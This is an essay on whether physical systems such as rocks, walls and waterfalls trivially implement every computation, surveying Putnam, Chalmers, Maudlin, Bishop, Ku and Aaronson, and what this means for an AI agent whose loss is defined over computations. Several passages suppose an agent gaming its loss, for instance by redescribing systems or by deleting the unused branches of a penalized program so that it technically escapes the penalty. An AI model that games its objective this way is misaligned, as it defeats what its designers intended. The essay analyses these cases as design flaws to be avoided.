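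Counting runs of a computation is awkward even if we ignore rocks. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) mentions "slicing problems" alongside triviality problems. These arise because one could apparently divide a computation into several, each with its own experience. Suppose we sliced every wire and transistor in the computer lengthwise, so that both halves kept carrying the same signals. If there are now two runs of S, it is hard to say why there weren't two before, and a computer with thicker wires would seem to contain more happiness. A computer that performs every step three times and takes a majority vote, to guard against errors, raises a similar question. Kosoy's agents avoid these puzzles because they count all copies of a computation as one.

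### What do programs output?

Suppose S ends by printing the number of people who are happy at that moment, and the number is 412. The output would be 412 even if nobody ever ran S, just as 7 × 9 would be 63 even if nobody ever multiplied. Putnam's argument therefore doesn't affect a loss that depends only on outputs, because the loss is the same whether or not a rock runs S.

The problem is that the loss also doesn't depend on whether the computer runs S. The output is 412 whether or not the agent presses the switch, so the agent would be indifferent to pressing it even if rocks didn't run S.

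An output loss can still distinguish between some actions, because the agent is a program and its decision is one of its outputs. The designers could write a large program W that simulates a world containing the agent's code, the computer and the switch. W's output then depends on what the agent's code decides, and the designers could define the loss to be low if the computer in W ends up on. But they have to choose W, including its laws of physics, before the agent has studied the world. If the physics is wrong, the agent will be looking after a world other than the real one. Avoiding such problems was a large part of the reason for valuing computations.

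Kosoy and Appel's losses can depend on what programs output and on which facts about computations are physically manifest, which means roughly which computations the universe runs. If the universe ran every computation, the second factor would be the same for all actions, and only the outputs could make the loss differ between them.

### Why this is worse than a rock with a mind

Philosophers usually discuss triviality as a problem for theories of the mind. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies objections to the idea that computers could be conscious, and lists triviality among the objections about physical organization and implementation.

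Someone who thinks that minds are computations can, if necessary, accept that rocks have minds. This is surprising but could be true, and the theory still makes a claim about the world. Brian Tomasik (2014) comes close to this view in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*. He thinks that consciousness is intrinsic to computation and that all physical processes are computations, which he says amounts to a kind of panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere. Yet he has spent years thinking about how to reduce suffering. He can still have preferences because he also thinks that different systems perform different computations, and that these have very different kinds of consciousness.

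The problem with a loss that gives every outcome the same number is that it can't guide a choice, not that it is surprising or false. A philosopher can get used to the idea that rocks are conscious, but an agent can't get used to this loss in the same way, because the loss leaves no difference between outcomes for the agent to act on.

If too many physical systems turn out to run the right computation, a philosopher can also add a physical condition to the theory of mind, for instance that the computation must run in living neurons. Adding this condition does not solve the agent's problem. If the agent wants S to run in living neurons, its loss depends on biology. When its theory of physics changes, it will need to know what counts as a neuron, which is the ontological crisis again.

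In another respect, designing the agent is easier than explaining consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* notes that even if we settled that a system computes only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances, there would still be a puzzle about consciousness, which seems to depend on what a system is actually doing. The agent's designer doesn't have to solve this puzzle. If the designer can state a relation between computers and programs that rocks don't satisfy, the agent can value that relation.

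### Is the agent right to be indifferent?

One could reply that nothing has gone wrong, because the agent wanted S to run and S is running in every rock. The agent would then have nothing left to do, like a person whose only wish was for there to be infinitely many prime numbers.

This is right about the agent. Decision theory allows constant losses, so the agent isn't making a mistake by its own standards, but a constant loss does suggest that its designers made one. Suppose someone tells a mother that, under a suitable mapping, the kitchen wall is running a simulation of her child having a good dinner. She will go on cooking, and it would be odd to say that she has failed to appreciate good news. It is more natural to conclude that the existence of such a mapping isn't what she wants for her child.

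The indifference would also be harmful, since few agents care about only one thing. Suppose the agent's loss is the sum of a large term for S and a tiny term for electricity use. If the term for S is constant, the agent's choices depend only on the tiny term, so it leaves the computer off.

### If only small computations run everywhere

Even if unlimited pancomputationalism is false and rocks don't run chess programs, a weaker version might be true, in which every physical process runs some very small programs. In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik gives the example of an automaton that goes from one state to another on any input. Any process implements this automaton if we call everything before a certain time the first state and everything after it the second. Tomasik thinks it does so robustly, since the process would have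 gone from "before" to "after" whatever else happened.

This is not a serious problem for an agent whose loss depends only on which programs run. The small programs run whatever the agent does, so their contributions cancel when it compares actions, and it can still affect whether S runs. The designers just have to make sure that the programs they care about are big enough not to run regardless. A selfish agent's own code presumably is, but a simulation of three carbon atoms for a very short time might not be, so a diamond maximizer may get credit for the smallest diamonds whatever it does.

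An agent that adds up the value of everything that runs is in more trouble, and Tomasik's own proposal shows why. He suggests taking all interpretations of a physical system at once and weighting them by how plausible they are. If p is a physical system, i an interpretation, c(p,i) the computation that p performs under i, V the moral value of a computation, and w the weight of the interpretation, then

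value of p = Σ V(c(p,i)) · w(p,i,c(p,i)),

where the sum is over all interpretations and the weights for any one system add up to 1. One option is to make the weight proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns a description of the physical system into a description of the computation. An interpretation that takes 1,000 more bits to write down then gets about 10³⁰¹ times less weight. This should deal with the rock that plays chess, because its mapping has to spell out the game. But the interpretation that divides everything into before and after is about as short as interpretations get.

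Small computations therefore get high weights, and they are everywhere. Suppose one of them is worth 10⁻²³ times as much as a run of S, and each of the 10²⁸ atoms in a wall performs one. Together they are worth 100,000 runs of S. If pressing the switch reduced their number by one part in ten thousand, the agent would lose ten times as much in the wall as it gained in the computer. Tomasik says that such computations may have too little value to dominate, but that one could also accept that they do dominate, which would support other arguments that suffering in fundamental physics outweighs everything else.

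The weights also don't determine what counts as one system. They add up to 1 for the wall, but if we treat the wall as a thousand separate bricks, they add up to 1 for each brick, and the total could be a thousand times larger.

### Popcorn and joke interpretations

Tomasik comes close to describing the indifferent agent in an appendix to the essay on Reducing Suffering. He imagines three identical software copies of a person's brain, one in a blue room and two in red rooms. Each copy has to bet on the colour of its room without seeing it. If the person wants as many copies as possible to win, they should bet on red, because two of the three will then win. But suppose the person also identifies with copies of themselves in the walls of buildings, under what Tomasik, following the philosopher Gary Drescher, calls joke interpretations. Some of those copies win money regardless of what happens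 in the coloured rooms, so Tomasik writes of the person's algorithm that "it doesn't much matter what it chooses".

His practical advice is to care about the systems that will carry out the decision. When the person bets on red, all three computers go on to place the bet. A mapping under which the wall implemented the person up to that moment almost certainly fails at the next step, unless someone extends it afterwards to fit what the wall did.

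Michael Johnson argues in *Against Functionalism* (2017) that this sort of answer concedes too much. He was writing for the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for a mathematical theory of conscious experience, and criticizing the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that Tomasik had co-founded to study how to reduce suffering. Johnson asks the reader to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived interpretation, the popcorn has just simulated someone being tortured, and under others it hasn't. If suffering is a matter of computation, he argues, there is no clear answer to whether you tortured anyone.

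Online discussions often use a waterfall as the object. If a waterfall is already running the happy minute in S, and running it again adds nothing, then there is no reason to build the computer. An ethics on which repeats do count would have to count the runs in waterfalls too.

Johnson's main complaint is that such a theory can't settle disagreements. Tomasik and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky both think that minds are computations, but Tomasik believes that many animals suffer and Yudkowsky is confident that they don't. Johnson says that you can care about something only to the extent that you can define it objectively. He invents a substance called gnireffus ("suffering" backwards) and asks what we would think of people who called it the worst thing in the cosmos but admitted that nobody could say objectively what contained it.

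Tomasik agrees that computations are relative to an interpretation, but he thinks the same is true of tables. Any large enough block of marble contains the shape of a table, if you carve it out in your mind. Nobody concludes from this that shape is irrelevant to being a table, and some things are still more naturally tables than others.

This seems to answer Johnson's stronger claim, that it is provably impossible to work out which computations matter. Having many interpretations doesn't prove that none is better than the rest, and Johnson agrees that some are more natural and encourages Tomasik to make this systematic. But a vague idea of a table is good enough for people because little depends on the borderline cases. An agent that searches billions of possible actions for the one with the lowest loss may well choose a borderline case, particularly if such cases take few resources to produce.

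### Three requirements

A usable loss over computations has to meet three requirements. They come from the failures described above and are not a standard test in the literature. We can use them to check whether each reply to Putnam would help the agent.

The first is that the agent's action must affect which computations run. What runs has to differ between switching the computer on and leaving it off, but it needn't differ between every two actions. It doesn't matter, for example, if S runs equally well whether or not the agent is humming.

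The second is that redescribing a system must not change which computations it runs. When we described the rock's history in seconds, the number of runs went from 60 to 3,600, though the rock did nothing different. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* identifies three choices someone has to make to say that a physical system implements an algorithm: where to draw the boundary around the system, which of its inputs and outputs to attend to, and what its states mean. If the loss depends on choices like these and leaves them to the agent, the agent can lower its loss much more easily by choosing differently than by doing any work.

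The third requirement is that two informed agents must be able to agree on what runs. A definition could meet the second requirement but fail this one. Suppose S counts as running in a system if the agent could find it there within an hour of searching. This doesn't depend on how the agent describes the system, but a faster agent would find S in more places. By contrast, suppose the computer runs S encrypted, using a method that computes on scrambled data without unscrambling it. An agent with the key can see that S is running, while an agent without it sees only noise. The second agent is merely ignorant, provided that it would agree once it had the key.

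Tomasik could try to meet the third requirement by writing his weights into the loss. Two agents with the same loss would then have the same weights, and any remaining disagreement about popcorn would be an ordinary disagreement about values. But someone would have to write down weights for interpretations of physical systems, in whatever terms physics turns out to use. Kosoy and Appel also give a practical reason why agreement matters. If a person hands their loss function to an AI, the two are minimizing the same thing only if they agree about which computations are running.

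## The reply from counterfactuals and causal structure

The best-known answer to Putnam is that his rock went through the right states once, by luck, and that a computer must also be able to go through the right states when its inputs are different. A printed score of a chess game lists the moves White made, but it doesn't show what White would have played if Black had castled instead. A chess program has a reply to that move even if no opponent ever makes it.

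Chalmers distinguishes two readings of "whenever the system is in state p, it goes on to state q". The weak reading covers only what happened between 12:00 and 12:07. It is true if q followed every time the rock was in p, and trivially true if the rock was never in p. Read as a strong conditional, the sentence covers what the rock would do if it were in p, however it got there. Chalmers holds that implementation requires strong conditionals.

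The rock doesn't satisfy the counterfactual conditionals even for the transitions that took place. It went from a to b under the particular light, heat and gravity that reached it. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock's atoms would have moved differently, and its total state might well have been outside all seven of Putnam's pieces.

Putnam's recipe does worse with transitions that never took place. Suppose the automaton has states C, D and E besides A and B, with the rule that C goes to D and D goes to E. A run that starts in A visits only A and B, so the recipe assigns no physical state to C. We could pick some state that the rock was never in and call it C, but we would have no reason to expect the rock to go from there to whatever we called D.

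Chalmers therefore amends the definition so that the mapping has to cover every formal state, and a strong conditional has to hold for every transition in the automaton's rule. The equation f(N(p)) = δ(f(p)) stays the same, but it now has to hold for every physical state that the mapping assigns a formal state, including those the system never enters. Putnam had matched the rock to a trace of the automaton (an observation Chalmers credits to Joseph O'Rourke), and many different automata can share a trace.

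Putnam anticipates this kind of objection in the body of his book, where he considers the demand that if the rock had not been in a, it would not have gone into b. On David Lewis's theory of causation, we check this by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the rock isn't in a. Putnam objects that similarity between worlds is even vaguer than the notion we are trying to explain. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't depend on similarity between worlds. They cover all situations in which the system is in a, or perhaps most of them, however unlike the actual one. He compares them to the law of gravity, which wouldn't be a law if it only held between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

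### Twitches and falling stones

Putnam said that the rock's being in state a causes it to go into state b, so part of the dispute is about what counts as a cause. Chrisley argues in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that Putnam's notion of causation is too weak.

The notion comes from mathematical physics, and Putnam illustrates it with an example. Smith drops a stone on a glass, and his face twitches at the same moment. Suppose the boundary conditions allow only two histories, one in which he both drops the stone and twitches, and one in which he does neither. A mathematically omniscient being could then predict the broken glass from the twitch as easily as from the stone. The formalism doesn't distinguish the two relations, so by this standard the twitch causes the glass to break. Putnam admits that common sense is in some respects more reasonable here, but he thinks the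 common-sense notion depends on those vague comparisons between worlds.

Chrisley answers that we have a notion of causation precisely to distinguish the stone from the twitch. He thinks Putnam has shown, at most, that an account of computation will be as permissive as the account of causation it relies on: "If one sees causation everywhere, then one will see computation everywhere."

Chrisley shows why causes matter with the example of a computer screen playing an animation of a Turing machine, in which each picture corresponds to one state of the machine. The pictures appear in the right order, but the processor and memory produce them all, and no picture causes the next. Chrisley concludes that the screen depicts a Turing machine but isn't one. In practice, someone who knows how a laptop's voltages correspond to its program can predict its next state, while someone with Putnam's mapping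 has to wait to see what the rock does and then add that to the mapping.

Chrisley also doesn't grant Putnam's principle that a system's total states never repeat. A switch that flips each time a clock ticks might return to the state it was in two ticks earlier. But one can rebuild Putnam's argument without that principle.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers rebuilds the argument by supposing that the rock has a part that reliably goes through a series of states 1, 2, 3 and so on, whatever is happening around it. He calls this part a clock, and thinks most physical systems probably contain one, perhaps in their radioactive decay. He also supposes that the rock has a dial, a part with many settings that stays where it is set. Marks on the rock could serve as the dial.

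Take an automaton in which A goes to B, B goes to A, C goes to D, and D goes to A. If it starts in A, it never reaches C or D. Suppose the dial is in fact at 1. We label the states as follows:

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

As before, the mapping groups the physical states that share a letter. Only the top row ever happens, but the bottom row satisfies the strong conditionals for C and D. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock was at 1, the clock would have moved to 2 and the dial would have stayed put, so the system would have gone from C to D. A lorry makes no difference, because the clock is reliable. The last column needs something to follow it, so Chalmers lets the clock run forever. If an automaton has states that no row has reached, we use more settings of the dial.

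So every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, even if implementation requires the strong conditionals to hold. Chalmers takes this to show that such automata are the wrong tool for describing a mind. Without inputs, an automaton's states form one or a few chains that never branch and that end in loops. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person's whole life without thinking, but the person would have acted differently if things had gone slightly differently.

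One might object that a blind, deaf and paralysed person has no inputs or outputs but still has a mind. Chalmers replies that if something stimulated the person's visual cortex, their state would change in interesting ways. We only have to count inputs as arriving at the cortex instead of the eye.

The result is a problem for the agent next to the switched-off computer, because the program the agent values, S, takes no input. If the designers described S as a plain list of states with a rule for moving between them, then anything in the room with a clock and a dial, such as the oven timer, is already running S, even though requiring strong conditionals rules out an unreliable rock.

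### The prime tester with a notepad

A clock's states are harder to map onto those of an automaton with inputs, because the automaton's next state depends on the input. The clock goes from state 4 to state 5 whichever key someone presses, so the mapping might have to send state 5 to two formal states, one for each key.

Chalmers repairs this as well by adding an input memory, a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We can then label each of these physical states with the formal state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. If some formal states never come up on any sequence of inputs, we turn the dial to 2 and start again from one of them. The strong conditionals about internal states then all hold, so any system with an input memory and a dial implements every automaton that shares its input-output behaviour.

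The box and the prime tester both output only zeros, and Putnam's recipe matched them on a single run. Strong conditionals rule out that match, because the recipe doesn't settle what the box would have done with 92 instead of 91. But suppose the box also has a notepad. When it receives 91 it writes "91", and at each later step it adds a dash to show that nothing new has arrived. We map "91" to the state in which the tester starts work on 91, "91 –" to the state that follows, and so on. We do the same for 92 and every other number. Under this mapping, the box would go through the right states for any input, so by the definition it is testing for primes, although we did all of the division ourselves when we wrote the mapping.

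Chalmers calls this quite counterintuitive and says we seem to be stuck with it. It also nearly revives Putnam's charge that functionalism collapses into behaviourism. Any two people who behaved alike would be mentally alike, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial in their pocket. A giant lookup table, which lists an output for every possible series of inputs, might implement every automaton with the same behaviour. (A finite table runs out at some point, but Chalmers notes that human lives do too.)

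The counterfactual reply does better with a related case from Chrisley. A program calculates spacecraft trajectories on three occasions, and a table contains just those three answers. By Putnam's standard the two do the same thing over that period, but only the program could answer a fourth question. The reply therefore handles short tables, but not the notepad, which is ready for any question.

The natural requirement that internal states affect the output might disqualify the real prime tester along with the box. The box would output 0 without its notepad, but the real tester's calculations don't affect its output either. Chalmers leaves open whether the real tester would be disqualified and looks for a different flaw in the box.

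### Automata made of parts

He finds it in the fact that the formal states have no parts. In a finite-state automaton a state is just a letter, whereas a laptop's state consists of the contents of billions of memory cells that affect one another. Chalmers therefore defines a *combinatorial-state automaton*. Its state is a list of components,

[S¹, S², …, Sⁿ],

each of which can take a finite number of values. For each component there is a rule that gives its next value from the whole previous list and any inputs, although often only a few neighbouring components matter. To implement the automaton, a physical system must divide into distinct regions, one for each component. Each region has its own mapping from physical states to values. And the strong conditionals must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur.

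An ordinary finite-state automaton with enough states can simulate any finite automaton whose states have parts, so the parts add no computing power. But they make the automaton much harder for a physical system to implement. An automaton with 100 components that are each 0 or 1 has about 10³⁰ possible states, and the system has to be disposed to make the right transition from every one of them.

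An example with three components, x, y and z, shows how this blocks the notepad. At each step, x becomes 1 if y and z differ and 0 if they are the same. Each of the three regions has its own notepad, which records only the inputs. Suppose y and z are the same. After the next input, the first notepad must be in a state that maps to 0. But the regions vary independently. If the third region had been in a state that gave z the other value, the new x should have been 1. The first notepad would contain the same record in both cases, so the mapping would have to send that record to both 0 and 1.

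The fake can only survive if each notepad also records what is in the others. Chalmers works out what this would take. If the regions hold strings a, b and c and the input is I, then at the next step all three must hold the string abcI. Each string is now about three times as long as before, and at the following step it triples again. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of

3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷.

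If the first string were a millimetre long, the last would be about 5 × 10⁴⁴ metres long, and the observable universe is less than 10²⁷ metres across. With n components, the length grows by a factor of n at each step, so an automaton with a billion components would pass 5 × 10⁴⁴ metres in six steps. Chalmers estimates that a fake brain would fill the universe within a fraction of a second of the brain's life.

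Searle's wall almost certainly fails this test too. Some pattern in its molecules may match a run of WordStar, but the molecules won't satisfy the strong conditionals for all the states WordStar could have been in.

### What the definition still gets wrong

The exploding system satisfies the definition, although it seems to be a fake. One could accept it as genuine, since a system of that size may really contain every computation, much as the library Borges imagined contains every possible book. Chalmers would rather exclude it. He suggests requiring each formal transition to have a uniform causal mechanism instead of a long list of special cases, or requiring the recorded information to be causally relevant, but he doesn't work out either idea. The problem hardly matters for an agent acting in a universe like ours, where no system could keep growing at that rate.

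The demand for distinct regions causes trouble even for ordinary computers. A computer with virtual memory moves data around as space becomes free and keeps a pointer to the new location, so a component of the program may be in one chip now and in a different chip a minute later. On a strict reading of the definition, such a computer doesn't implement the program.

Chalmers can't simply drop the demand that each component of the automaton's state correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Without it, any system that implemented the flattened automaton, in which each whole list counts as a single letter, would also implement the one with parts. We could define "x is 1" as the group of all total states whose letter stands for a list in which x is 1, and do the same for every other component. Each component would then correspond to a grouping of states of the whole system.

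He proposes either a looser kind of independence or a two-stage definition. Under the second, the computer strictly implements a more complicated automaton that includes the pointers, and mathematicians work out how that automaton relates to the original program. This looks promising, but the relation between the two automata will need limits of its own, because without them someone could use it to find any program inside any other.

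### Machinery that never moves

Strong conditionals concern what would have happened if things had been different. It is hard to see how that could affect what is happening now, and several philosophers have thought this problem defeats the reply, at least for theories of consciousness. Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989) gave the classic argument seven years before Chalmers's paper. Chalmers mentions it in a note and says it needs its own in-depth treatment.

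Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while running a program. He rules out states that differ only in the time of day, such as a rock's sitting on a table from 12:00 to 12:01 and from 12:01 to 12:02, so he isn't relying on anything like Putnam's recipe. He imagines a clockwork Turing machine called Klara, perhaps as big as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. According to the theory he is attacking, some program, run from some starting arrangement of the troughs, produces a conscious experience, such as a toothache.

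Next he rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara will visit them. If she visits a trough twice, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe. He can now replace Klara with a mechanical arm that moves from left to right, filling some troughs and emptying others. The arm does to the water exactly what Klara would have done. But it would do the same whatever was in the troughs, so nobody who thinks that minds are computations would say that it has a toothache.

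Maudlin then adds the missing counterfactuals. Each trough gets a float, and a chain runs from the float to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood jams that copy's gears at the right point in the program. If the contents of a trough are not as expected, the float moves and pulls the block out, that copy of Klara takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. It would respond correctly to any arrangement of the troughs, so it is running the program.

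But on the original arrangement no float moves, the chains hang slack, and all the copies of Klara stand still. Nothing happens that didn't happen with the arm alone. On the computational theory, Olympia has a toothache and the arm alone does not, even though they differ only in machinery that does nothing.

This contradicts what Maudlin calls the supervenience thesis, that a person's experience at a given time depends only on the physical activity at that time. He sharpens the conflict by hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each copy of Klara. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the block came out. With it in place, the counterfactuals no longer hold, so Olympia no longer has a toothache. Her pain would also be gone on the first run after the chains had rusted too much to pull out a block.

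One could say that if the counterfactuals differ, the physical process differs too. Maudlin answers with a pinball machine. If we remove a few pins that the ball never touches, the ball follows the same path for the same reasons, even though some other shot would have gone differently. He also imagines two complete recordings of a brain in which the same neurons fire in the same pattern. If someone cut an unused connection after the first recording and before the second, a computationalist might have to say that the person was conscious the first time and unconscious the second.

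### Deleting the code that never runs

Bishop reached a similar conclusion by starting from Putnam's argument. In *Dancing with pixies*, he claims only that, over a limited time, every open system implements the trace of a given program running on a given input.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, illustrates this with a wheel that Alan Turing described. The wheel has three positions and moves to the next one every second unless a brake is on. A diagram of its states has branches, because what happens next depends on the brake. If we know that the brake stays off, the branches disappear and the wheel repeats the sequence 1, 2, 3. By Putnam's method, a counter like a car's odometer can match that sequence, or the sequence of states that any program goes through on a known input. If going through such a sequence makes a robot conscious, open systems everywhere are conscious in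 the same way.

Chalmers would say that the counter lacks the strong conditionals. Bishop therefore imagines a robot, R1, that has them all and is looking at a red square. One by one, he deletes the transitions that the robot doesn't take, until he has R2, a robot with a single unbranching series of states. Every robot along the way goes through the same states and reports the same red square. If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, then at some point the experience faded or vanished because he deleted instructions that were never going to run. He finds this implausible.

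The argument adapts one of Chalmers's own, in which chips replace a person's neurons one at a time. As Bishop reports it, Chalmers replied that the cases differ because R1 is sensitive to its input, whereas R2 "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Bishop answers that sensitivity can't matter. Suppose the cable from R1's camera fails, so that the memory holding the camera's picture is stuck on the red square. R1 is now insensitive to what is in front of it, but it reads the same numbers as before, so its experience should be the same.

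This answer is weaker than the argument it defends. With the cable broken, R1 is still sensitive to the contents of the picture memory, and Chalmers could move the inputs inwards, as he did for the paralysed person. But the deletions don't depend on the broken cable. Calling R2 a clockwork toy describes how it differs from R1 but doesn't explain why that difference should affect what either of them sees.

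### Attempts to rescue the computational theory

*The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), published in the *Journal of Philosophy* two years after Maudlin's paper appeared there, replies that Olympia isn't computing, because in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does, and the water in the troughs doesn't make the arm do anything. This would remove the contradiction, since neither the arm nor Olympia would have a toothache. It would also mean that strong conditionals aren't enough for implementation, as the notepad already suggested.

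Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, takes the distinction between structure and activity further. On his theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that implements the program. A system can therefore implement a program as it runs on some inputs without the extra machinery needed to run it on others. A rock probably fails Klein's condition, because its changes depend so much on outside influences. A clock is a harder case, because its changes come from its own construction.

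The requirement that each component of a state occupy a distinct region might give Chalmers another answer to Olympia. While the arm is moving, its position fixes Olympia's entire internal state. If the program's internal state has several components, they all share one region, so Olympia doesn't implement the version with separate components. This seems right, but it doesn't help with Bishop's intermediate robots, which can keep every component where it was and lose only the transitions they weren't going to make.

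We also can't drop the unused transitions and require only that each part of the computation's state map to a separate physical region. If a system only has to match one trace, Putnam's method works on each region separately, as long as no region repeats a state. So the counterfactual requirement is mainly what excludes rocks, and it also makes idle machinery matter.

### What the agent gets

Much of this is less worrying for an agent that values computations than for a theory of pain. The supervenience thesis is plausible for toothaches, which happen at particular times, but it is much less plausible that a machine's current activity alone determines whether it is running a program. Whether a bridge is safe for lorries depends on what would happen if one drove over it, even when none does. An agent could value running programs in a sense that likewise depends on what the machine would do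 in other circumstances.

The agent's designers might not like the results, however. Suppose a program T simulates a miserable minute, and the agent's loss is high if T runs. Someone has already run T and kept a list of the branches it took. The agent wants T's output for some other purpose, so it deletes the branches not on the list and runs what is left. The same numbers go through the same memory cells, but many of the strong conditionals fail. By the definition, T isn't running, so the agent incurs no penalty. Programmers already strip out unused branches to make software faster. Maudlin makes a similar complaint about intelligence, that Olympia would solve a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out and stupidly with them in.

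Chalmers's account does well on the requirement that actions affect what runs. If the designers specify S with its components, then neither the switched-off computer nor the oven timer is running S, and pressing the switch makes a difference to whether S runs. Smashing the computer into 500 pieces produces no runs of S, rather than 500 a minute.

It also does fairly well on redescription. A system implements S if a suitable mapping exists, no matter who writes it down, and no agent can create one by dividing the rock's history into seconds instead of minutes. In an online exchange with someone who thought that no mapping between physics and computation could be independent of one's frame of reference, even in theory, Jessica Taylor pointed to Chalmers's approach and replied that it seems hard to prove a negative. But the designers have to decide how many components S has. If S has only one,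 a timer implements it, and if S has a million, hardly any system does. They can choose the number once and write it into the loss, so the agent can't exploit it. A more awkward problem is that the loss would rise whenever the operating system moved some of S's data to another chip. The loss also depends on the concept of a region, which comes from our current physics, so an agent that comes to believe in a physics without regions of space will have to work out what its loss now refers to.

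The account is least finished on whether informed agents would agree. No computer satisfies the strong conditionals in every possible situation, because a hammer blow would stop any computer. Chalmers leaves open whether to exclude extraordinary circumstances. Suppose a laptop runs S perfectly except that it would crash if anyone nearby made a phone call, and nobody does. Two agents could know everything about the laptop and still disagree about whether phone calls are extraordinary. The designers could require S to work in 99% of situations, but they would then need a way to measure how common each situation is, even though most of them never happen.

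Chrisley argues that even if every object ran every program, it would still be useful to explain some objects as computers and not others, and that this usefulness may be enough to justify the description. This fallback would work for scientists, but an agent couldn't base its loss on usefulness without giving up on agreement with other agents, because agents may differ in what is useful to them.

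### A utility function built on Chalmers

June Ku has tried to apply this account of implementation to AI alignment. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces MetaEthical.AI, a project that defines an ethical goal for an AI in code. The goal directs the AI towards what people value, or would value if they had decided better by their own standards. It isn't a loss over computations. But to find out what people value, the AI first has to find out which decision-making computation each brain implements, and Ku adapts Chalmers's account for that step.

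If Putnam were right, this step would be hopeless, because every brain and every rock would implement every decision procedure and so hold every set of values. Ku considers Chalmers's reply the most satisfactory answer to Dust Theory, the science-fiction writer Greg Egan's version of the idea that scattered matter could contain whole minds. But Ku adds that the reply needs a coherent and not too liberal notion of reliable causation, which Chrisley also points out.

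The definition starts from a causal model of a brain in the style of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a model specifies which variables depend on which others, and so what would happen if one were changed. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, an implementation function then maps brain states to the states of a decision algorithm, which contains things such as beliefs and preferences. The function has to satisfy the equation from the simple mapping account, and Ku requires the equation to hold for the brain's responses to all possible inputs, not just for one trace.

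Many algorithms may still pass, and Ku chooses among them using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we understand a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so explains its behaviour well. The best algorithm greatly compresses the brain's workings, has coherent beliefs, acts sensibly on its preferences and explains as much of the brain as possible. The AI then simulates ways the person might revise their values, gives more weight to those that better meet the person's own standards for deciding, and combines the results across people.

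Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. When a commenter doubted that anyone knew how to carry out steps such as finding a brain's rational values, Ku replied that the only uncomputable quantity in the code was the length of an object's shortest possible description, and that an approximation could replace it. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests at the time, mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

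So the project shows that one can write down a goal based on Chalmers's account, which most discussions of implementation don't attempt. It doesn't show how an agent would get the causal model. In this first version, Ku takes the world's basic variables as given, perhaps by an oracle or by whatever model the AI has already inferred. The definition would still apply under a new theory of physics if someone could express that theory as a causal model, but applying it to two such models with different variables could give different decision algorithms for the same brain.

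## The reply that restricts the mapping

The box with a notepad passed as a prime tester only because whoever wrote its mapping had already done the division. Many people have the same complaint about Putnam's rock, that all the computing goes into writing the mapping and the rock contributes nothing. If that is the problem, we could fix it by limiting which mappings count. The most precise limit comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems.

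### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a waterfall instead of a rock. The water starts in one of n possible states, and physics takes each starting state to a different final state. If we number the starting states from 1 to n, we can number the final states in any order, so we can make the waterfall carry out any rearrangement of the numbers. For example, to make 1 go to 3, we write "3" on the final state that follows starting state 1. The waterfall plays chess if the numbers stand for chess positions and good replies to them.

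Aaronson asks how we would use a waterfall to choose a chess move. We would need one procedure to turn a chess position into a starting state of the water, and another to turn the final state into a move. With a chess computer, both are easy, because we press some keys and read the screen. With the waterfall, Aaronson thinks any procedure that worked would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem by itself. He conjectures that for every chess program that uses a waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that takes about as much time and memory.

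Here are some made-up numbers for the work that the translating procedures have to do, not counting anything that happens inside the device.

| Device | Steps to find a good move using the device | Steps to find one without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess computer | 1,000 | 10 billion |
| Waterfall | 10 billion | 10 billion |

Taking away the chess computer makes the job take ten million times longer, while taking away the waterfall makes no difference. If Aaronson's conjecture is true, we don't need to mention anyone's interpretation of the waterfall to say that it isn't playing chess.

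Nobody has proved the conjecture, and a proof would need detailed knowledge of how waterfalls behave. It would also need a way of writing down states of the water, and an opponent could cheat by writing each final state with the right chess move attached. Aaronson replies that every computational problem fixes how its inputs and outputs are written. Factoring would be trivial if we always wrote numbers as lists of their prime factors, but nobody would count that as solving the original problem.

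Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem counts as hardest if a translating program could solve all the others by consulting a solver for it. If the translating program may itself run in polynomial time, it can solve the others without the solver, so every problem qualifies. The usual remedy is to weaken the translating program, for instance by limiting its working memory to about log n bits for an input of length n. For an input of a million symbols, that is about 20 bits, enough to remember a place in the input but not much more. Aaronson concludes that calling a waterfall's computation equivalent to a chess program's is meaningful only if the translator is too weak to solve either problem alone.

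This restriction gives the agent by the switched-off computer what it needs in the easy cases. A translator can work out from the oven timer how many steps S would have taken by now, but still has to run S to find out what state those steps lead to. When the computer is on, the translator only has to read its memory.

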